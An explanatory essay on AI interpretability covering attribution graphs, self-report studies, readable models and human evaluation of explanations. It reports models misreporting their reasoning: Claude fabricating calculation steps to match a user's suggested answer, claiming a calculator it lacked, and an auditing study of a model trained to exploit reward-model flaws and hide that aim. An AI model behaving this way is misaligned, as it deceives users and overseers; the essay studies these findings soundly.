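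Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

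The fifth step matters because the graph describes the replacement model, and some of its chains of features may not exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results. But their procedure holds the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that the effects there will agree with the graph. The effect on the final answer is better evidence because the procedure does not guarantee that it will agree.

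Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. So someone who wanted an explanation of one particular answer would probably not get a satisfactory one from this method.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To find out what the addition features do, the researchers ran the model on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew the graph for 36 + 59 and found two routes working in parallel:

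- The approximate route adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
- The exact route adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and gets a sum ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The exact route uses something like a memorised table of one-digit sums.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They drew another graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features. Claude had described the method that schools teach instead of the one shown in the graph.

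Lindsey and colleagues trace this mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through weight adjustments that reduce its errors, so its explanation need not match its method.

Barez and colleagues classify this kind of failure as incompleteness and call the written account "lossy, not false", which seems too generous here. The model did combine the final digits, but it also reported carrying a 1, and the graph shows a rough estimate of the sum instead. The graph is incomplete, though, so it can't rule out a carrying step that the method missed.

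The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that the feature causes the last digit.

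### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't work out this cosine directly. The user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4, which looked like an ordinary calculation that confirmed his answer.

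The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer of 4. The model had worked backwards from that answer, dividing it by 5 because the next step was to multiply by 5. The correct cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model consistently produced steps that led to the new answer. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation of the square root of 64, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

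When given no suggested answer to the cosine problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing, although the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

Hint tests can detect that a suggestion changed an answer without looking inside the model. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the model's working. It does not explain why the model used the suggestion, because the method does not trace what causes the model to attend to it. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they would find, and they say that looking for a cause nobody suspects would be harder.

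### Representations that a model can put into words

The addition case raises the question of which internal patterns a model can report at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer they calculated

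J = average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

The *Jacobian lens* turns the activity in one of a model's layers into a ranked list of words. It uses a matrix, J, which measures how much the final layer changes, on average, when the activity in that earlier layer changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects on later words, so J captures what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say, not how the model uses it in one text. Multiplying the layer's activity by J and converting the result into words gives the list.

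One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

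The pattern for "spider" might have contained the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number.

The researchers also tested whether these word patterns matter more than the rest of the activity that represents the same concept. They used a different method to build a representation of each concept, then split it into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. In one test, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. In the other, it had to use a step that it did not state.

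| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest outputs | New answer to the reasoning problem ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The word patterns themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The word-pattern part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word patterns held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The word-pattern part produced most of the effect, although it accounted for only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation in the naming test and 10 to 15 per cent in the reasoning test. The last row suggests that the rest of the representation worked mainly by activating the word patterns again in later layers.

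Other tasks did not depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

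The team found the same division when the model tracked line length. One swap changed the count it reported from 46 characters to 65, but a similar swap did not change where it broke the line when continuing the text.

These experiments suggest one reason self-reports can fail. A report may accurately reflect the representation it comes from while a different representation drives the behaviour. If someone had asked the altered model why it was writing in that language, an answer about French would have come from a real internal state but been wrong about the text the model wrote.

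In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this with human introspection, which they think works mostly for slow, step-by-step thought. They suspect the addition case is a similar failure, but say there is not yet enough evidence.

The title of the study by Gurnee and colleagues refers to a theory about the brain, in which information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection of commentaries, see signs that the word patterns form one unified system but are not completely convinced. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings in an open-weight model. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue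 that the lens favours directions in which small disturbances grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network. They take no position on the workspace. The evidence that the patterns affect answers does not depend on whether they form such a workspace.

### Asking a model about its own state

Gurnee and colleagues also tested self-report directly. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and they wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. While the model read the prompt, they added the pattern for a single word, such as "lightning", to its activity. The model named the added word in most trials. The word did not appear earlier in the reply, so the pattern was not simply forcing the model to say it at every opportunity.

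This experiment tests whether a model can name a pattern, not whether it can tell that someone has added one. When no pattern was added, the model's most likely reply was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already present while the model read the prompt, so the reply may have had an internal source, but it was wrong as a report of an implanted thought because none had been implanted.

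An earlier study by Jack Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), did test whether models could detect an added concept. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the most favourable layer and strength. In control trials with nothing added, it almost never claimed to detect anything. A report of an added concept was therefore some evidence that one was present, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that nothing had been added.

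Training may improve self-report. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly chosen weights on the options' features. The researchers had set the weights, so they knew the right explanation. The models could report the weights with some accuracy, although their training had shown them only choices. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, including about decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make. A bank could use the same design to check whether its model correctly reports the weight it gives to income, but if the bank didn't know the weights, it would first have to estimate them from the model's decisions.

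In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their features represent, what happens when their internal activity is changed, and which parts of the input affect the output. The correct answers came from experiments on the models' internals. A model generally explained itself better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. This comparison is important because a model that only guessed from general knowledge of language models would have no such advantage. However, the training can only be as good as the experiments that supply the answers.

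Training a model to describe itself can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, by having it report on 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 176 word patterns connected with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. This change was welcome, but developers who train a model to explain its decisions need to check that it still makes them in the same way.

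### Several explanations of the same network

An intervention can confirm a false account of how a network works. In the earlier example, the researcher copies x + y from a run on 5, 3 and 9 into a run on 1, 2 and 4 and predicts an output of 12. She would also get 12 if the network stored x, y and z in three separate units and added them all at once, because copying the first two units gives 5 + 3 + 4.

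A colleague thinks the network computes y + z first. He copies the last two units instead and gets 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, as he predicted. Both accounts pass every test of this kind, although the network never computes either partial sum.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small trained networks for all the explanations that met the usual standards. They found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could fit the same part.

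In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection to causal abstraction, which requires a simple model to respond to interventions as the network does. To test this, researchers need a mapping between the network's activity and the parts of the simple model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to a language model that had random weights and could not do the task, because the mapping itself supplied the calculation.

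Features can mislead in a similar way. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) used a common method for breaking a network's activity into features. Features from untrained networks scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained ones. An untrained network still receives real text, so some of its units will respond to particular words or topics. A readable label therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned to use what the label describes.

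Researchers can answer some of these objections by restricting the translation to weighted sums of the network's activity. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues then no longer applies, but researchers have to assume that the network stores information in this form, and they may miss anything it stores differently. They can also run the same analysis on an untrained network and discount results that appear in both networks.

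Another safeguard is to test one intervention on many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to the correct ones for China, which would be surprising if the researchers had found a translation that suited only one question. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

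Several explanations of one network need not be a problem if they give the same answer to a person's question. For example, someone who wants only the total can ignore the order in which a network adds three numbers. But the order in which a bank checks gender and credit matters to Alice, because it determines whether her gender or her credit caused the refusal. In a case like hers, researchers would need an intervention for which the competing explanations predict different results.

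### Use by people outside the laboratory

A doctor could probably follow some of the simplified graphs. For one, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the symptoms of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested checking for vision problems. The graph led from her pregnancy and blood pressure to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not in the prompt, and then to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

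The researchers labelled and grouped the features by hand before anyone could read that graph, and they say their interactive display takes time to learn. Jia and Mu describe the method as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that this case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

The Jacobian lens takes less computation and produces ordinary words, but a list of words is easy to misread. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the list "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts relate. A list for Alice's application might contain "woman", "credit" and "refuse" whether or not her gender affected the decision. The lens also works only with concepts that correspond to single words or pieces of words, and some of its lists make no sense even to the researchers.

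In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could use internal methods to find a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what the aim was. Three found it, variously using internal features, the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

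Lindsey and colleagues later studied the internal features of the same kind of model. A feature connected with the flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of 100 when the same text was not formatted as a dialogue. When they suppressed such features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

The people in the auditing experiment were researchers, so it does not show that a doctor, a loan officer or a customer could do the same. Access made a large difference to the result, and a refused applicant has at best as much access as the fourth team, since she can usually submit only her own application.

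Internal interventions would be most useful to Alice's bank if its form had no gender entry to change. A model might still infer that she is a woman from her first name or her former school, as Claude inferred a spider from its web. Changing the name might not remove the inference, because the school would still support it. If an engineer could find the pattern for "woman" and replace it with the one for "man", he could test the effect of the inference itself, and the bank could tell Alice the result in one sentence.

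## Comparisons with models built to be readable

Alice's bank would not need to search a network for the pattern for "woman" if it used a *readable model*, one whose own rule people can inspect directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use such models for decisions that seriously affect people, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her argument has three main premises:

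- An explanation that always matched the opaque model would make that model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation in its place.
- An explanation that does not always match is sometimes wrong, so people cannot rely on it.
- For many high-stakes decisions, a readable model is just as accurate.

### Whether an explanation has to copy the model

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first, such as the one LIME fits. A second model that always matched the first could make the bank's decisions, but it might still explain them wrongly, as the weighted sum fitted to the Old Boys' Club Bank did.

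Rudin makes a similar point about models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a stand-in model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. Using it as an explanation would mean telling a defendant, falsely, that the original model predicted his arrest because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, depended on race.

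Neither the premise nor the similar objection from Afroogh and colleagues covers statements that are exactly true of a model without copying it, such as a counterfactual the bank has tested.

Rudin describes a stand-in that agrees with the opaque model 90 per cent of the time, and counts it as wrong the other 10 per cent. If a bank explains 1,000 decisions this way, the two models disagree on 100 of them. The bank can find those 100 by running both models, and withhold the explanations. The other 900 are more of a problem, because the models may reach the same decision for different reasons, and their outputs would not show this. The share of wrong explanations could therefore be well above 10 per cent.

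### Points and short lists of rules

A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives

- 1 point for two or more prior arrests,
- 1 more point for five or more,
- 1 point for a prior arrest under a local ordinance,
- 1 point for being 18 to 24 at release, and
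- −1 point for being 40 or older at release.

The total gives the risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The percentages come from the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1 per cent. If he were 45, he would score 0 and his predicted risk would be 26.9 per cent. A judge can also see that the score does not account for how serious the current crime is. COMPAS does not account for it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

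A computer program chose these items and points from data. Finding the best short rule is difficult because there are so many candidates. Another program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. With data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

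1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Longer questionnaires also create more chances for typing mistakes. If a clerk has a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

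### Seeing and editing the asthma rule

An additive model can use more information than a short list and still keep the effect of each feature separate. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a leading current version, Microsoft Research's *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). The training program starts with a flat curve for each feature. It adjusts one curve slightly to reduce the remaining error, moves on to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times. It can then add terms for pairs of features.

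The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is an early model of this type, so doctors who saw the asthma rule in it could also change the rule without retraining the model. Suppose that asthma subtracts 0.4 from a patient's score, and that the rest of the score is at the baseline of −2.2. These are the effects of two possible edits:

| Points for asthma | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| −0.4 (as learned) | 7% |
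| 0 (rule removed) | 10% |
| +0.4 (rule reversed) | 14% |

A neural network has no single number that doctors could edit in this way. In the readable model, they would still have to choose the new value using their own judgement, because the data do not contain it. Removing the asthma term may not remove the whole pattern. Some patients with asthma also have chronic lung disease, which lowers the score through a separate curve. Retraining the model without the asthma entry could make this worse, because other curves might change to compensate for the missing information.

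### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin claims that readable models are as accurate as opaque ones mainly for *structured data*, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. She had not found a high-stakes task that needed an opaque model, but she allows that one could exist. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. A readable additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models on that data.

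The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Matching its accuracy with a simple model therefore shows that the secrecy is unnecessary, but not that a simple model can match a complicated one.

More recent comparisons mostly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. Two of them, LightGBM and XGBoost, are popular programs that combine many decision trees into an opaque model. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 and EBM 0.9080, and XGBoost was within 0.0001 of EBM. On the 16 artificial datasets, EBM did best, with 0.9350 compared with 0.9301 for the better of the two opaque models.

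The paper's own models, which are more compact, scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower on average. If a bank ranked 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, a gap of 0.014 would mean about 14 more pairs in the wrong order.

The results were even closer in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which tested models on 88,413 survey respondents. EBM scored 0.8430, and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. EBM took 0.1 seconds to score everyone, while the best opaque model took more than 19 minutes. Target leakage means that an input gives away the answer, as a prescription for heart medicine would. According to the title, such inputs explain high reported accuracy better than the type of model does.

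Two other studies are less favourable to readable models. One of them, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), introduces a readable model called CALM, which lost to XGBoost on 11 real-world datasets and matched or beat it on only three. CALM did at least as well as simple additive models on every dataset, so simple additive models would not have closed the gap with XGBoost. But EBM with pair terms beat CALM on eight datasets, so CALM was not the strongest readable model available.

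In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, but it still did worse than other opaque models. The researchers also used an opaque model to choose which pairs of features to include in this EBM.

These results give a bank little reason to assume that a readable model would predict defaults much less accurately, though it might still do worse on the bank's own data. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. This would show whether any gain in accuracy justifies the loss of readability.

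The comparisons also use fixed datasets, which may put readable models at a disadvantage. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team improved the predictions much more by reading the models and correcting the mistakes they noticed in the data.

### Many models with about the same accuracy

Rudin argues that accurate readable models often exist because many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. Researchers call these models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. This argument does not prove that a readable model exists for any particular task, and even if one does, a program may have trouble finding it.

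Models with the same overall accuracy can treat individuals differently. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers. One rule predicts default for anyone who recently moved house, another for anyone who recently changed jobs, and each gets 90 of the borrowers right. If the rules are wrong about different people, they disagree on 20 borrowers. If the bank used the house rule, it would refuse an applicant who had moved but kept her job, and could tell her exactly why, even though it would have lent her the money under the job rule.

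Neither rule shows why people default. If a factory closed, some workers may have moved away and others changed jobs, and many in both groups may have had trouble repaying because they lost income. The bank's rule shows why it made its decision, but it is weak evidence about what causes default, because an equally accurate rule might use a different factor. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite research showing that almost equally accurate models can differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

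If several models are equally accurate, a hospital can choose one whose rules its doctors find sensible, and a bank can choose one that does not use gender. But a loan applicant who receives a clear and faithful explanation of why she was rejected may not realise that another equally accurate model would have approved her loan.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

Additive models work well when each column of a table has a meaning of its own. The meaning of a word depends much more on its context. "The bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" contain the same words, so a model that only added up a score for each word could not tell them apart. No known language model is both readable and comparable in ability to today's leading ones. Researchers have instead tried to make neural networks easier to read.

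Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to be readable (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained them on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had few connections for a researcher to follow.

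Researchers measured readability by giving the models 20 simple tasks and removing as many parts as possible while keeping performance on each task at a set level. The remaining parts are called a *circuit*. Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present, and another identifies whether it is single or double. A later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

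Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would weaken this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for their account of the circuit, because they used it to predict errors they had not yet seen.

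The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later review, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

The small circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with simple English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the method for removing parts could also produce circuits for a task the model had no reason to learn, which was to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 parts got more than 95 per cent of these right.

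In a more realistic test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first person named. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences whose two names differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases. Drori blames the method for extracting circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori's version of that method differed somewhat from the one Gao and colleagues used.

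### Later attempts at readable language models

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests single weights instead of circuits. The researchers deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. Another language model then wrote a rule describing those places, and the researchers checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for about 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, against 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helped, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short description.

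*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of units that can be active at once instead of the number of weights. It reports compact, readable circuits and suggests that moderately widening the network can make up for the lost performance.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion weights. Just before the model chooses a word, it expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts. The score for each possible word is then

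score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

This equation is exact, so a user can see how much each named concept added to the score. Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 89 per cent of the total contribution, but a reader learns little from the unnamed ones. The equation covers only the last step, and an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active. A user might therefore learn that "credit risk" affected a word but not what in the application activated that concept.

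After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, compared with 27.9 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 55.4 per cent for the newer Llama 3 8B. Both Llama models are now old and small. Madsen and colleagues say that comparable models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability may not explain the whole gap. They also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that it caused only a small loss in performance, which did not grow with scale. All these figures come from the company that developed Steerling-8B.

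### Readable to specialists

A model that is readable in principle can still be difficult for most people to understand. In the comparison on 40 datasets, EBM had an average complexity count of 2,278 on the real-world data. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the curves and pair terms of such models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

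Shorter models are easier to read, but the right length depends on the reader. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, so most people could follow the five-item points score, but few could follow all 56 terms of the pneumonia model together. The sparse language models are even harder to follow. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's work for each circuit they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen those circuits for their apparent simplicity.

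If Alice's bank used an additive model with 50 curves, an auditor could calculate exactly how much her gender changed her score. Alice would probably not want to read all 50 curves, so the bank could send her only the three largest contributions. But the bank would then again be choosing what to leave out, and Alice would need someone with access to the full model to check that choice.

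## Experiments on whether people understand the model

A bank that sends Alice the three largest contributions to her score may have told her something true about its model, but it does not yet know whether she understands it. Researchers find out by asking people questions about a model after they have read an explanation. For the Old Boys' Club Bank, the questions might look like this:

| What researchers measure | Question | Right answer |
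|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand why the bank refused Alice? | None |
| Predicting an output | Will the bank lend to a man with good credit? | Yes |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Would the bank have lent to Alice if her credit had been good? | No |
| Identifying a cause | Did the bank refuse Alice because of her gender or her credit? | Her gender |

*Simulatability* is the ability to predict a model's outputs on new or altered inputs. It is the most common objective measure of understanding, but people can do well on it without knowing the cause of an output. Someone who thinks the bank checks credit first, as its rival does, would answer both prediction questions correctly but wrongly say that Alice was refused because of her credit.

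People can also predict a model well because they know its subject. If a model recognises dogs in photographs 95 per cent of the time, anyone who can recognise a dog can predict most of its answers without any explanation. Experiments therefore need a second group that sees no explanation, so that researchers can calculate

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

They also need to include cases that the model gets wrong, because only there does predicting the model differ from knowing the right answer.

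The best measure depends on what the person needs to do. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that divides understanding into six abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Alice mainly needs to assess whether the bank's refusal was fair, while an engineer there may need to design a better model.

### Feeling that one understands

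Self-rating is the easiest measure to collect and the least reliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how the devices work and rated their understanding again, and the second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, and often discover this only when they try to explain it.

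An explanation of a model could easily produce the same illusion. Alice knows what "income" and "years in job" mean, so a list of such words may feel clear to her even if she could not use it to predict any of the model's decisions.

Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people coloured saliency maps, known as heatmaps. The participants' average confidence was 73 per cent, but their average accuracy was 51 per cent. They answered yes 70 per cent of the time when the right answer was yes, and 67 per cent of the time when it was no. Someone who ignored the heatmaps and said yes to two thirds of the questions would have done about as well.

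Participants with visual impairments did about as well as the others but were less confident. A colour scheme designed for people with impaired colour vision did not close the confidence gap and sometimes widened it.

Many evaluations still rely on people's opinions. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) used causal graphs to explain how a program plays a strategy game. The researchers used numerical measures to test whether the graphs were faithful to the program. Their evidence from people was a small exploratory study in which experts found the graphs useful for inspecting the program's strategy. This supports developing the tool further, but the experts could have found it useful without being able to predict the program's next move.

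### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explainable AI don't even report users' opinions. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested a method on people. Some press reports, including Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, give the number as 126.

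The true share is probably much higher, because the search missed papers that described their experiments in other words. It looked for "human" or "user" followed closely by a word such as "test", "trial" or "feedback", but "study" was not on the list. For example, *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys of people, but its abstract contains none of the phrases.

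Suh and colleagues say that even if their figure of 0.7 per cent were ten times too low, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their methods on people. But two smaller reviews that they cite found higher shares. In one, about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had involved actual users. In the other, eight of 25 papers on programs that learn by trial and error had tested their explanations on users. These samples may not be typical of the whole field, but they suggest that 0.7 per cent is more of a lower limit than an estimate. In all three reviews, most papers did not test their explanations on people.

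Some of the 128 papers that tested explanations on people had weak experiments. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts or on students standing in for doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Suh and colleagues also note that experts can be greatly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design.

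### Predicting a readable model

People should be able to understand readable models, and Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either a few features or many. Participants first predicted the model's estimate for an apartment, then saw that estimate and gave their own.

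People who saw a formula with few features were best at predicting the model. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

These results are compatible because the two tasks require different knowledge. A person has to apply the model's formula to predict its price for an apartment, but to notice a mistake she has to judge, apart from the formula, whether that price makes sense. Following the arithmetic may leave her less attention for this. A loan officer who can reproduce a bank's score exactly may therefore still miss an obvious error in it.

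Researchers also use prediction to test language models' explanations of their own answers, but the observer is often another model. Hase and Potts, for example, used a language model as the simulator in their 2026 experiments. The simulator's predictions improved after training, which shows that the reasoning had come to contain useful information about the hint, but a person might not have found that information or known what to do with it.

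### Reading a model's reasoning

People may be poor at working out how a model uses its own reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could tell which sentence in a chain of thought had caused a later one.

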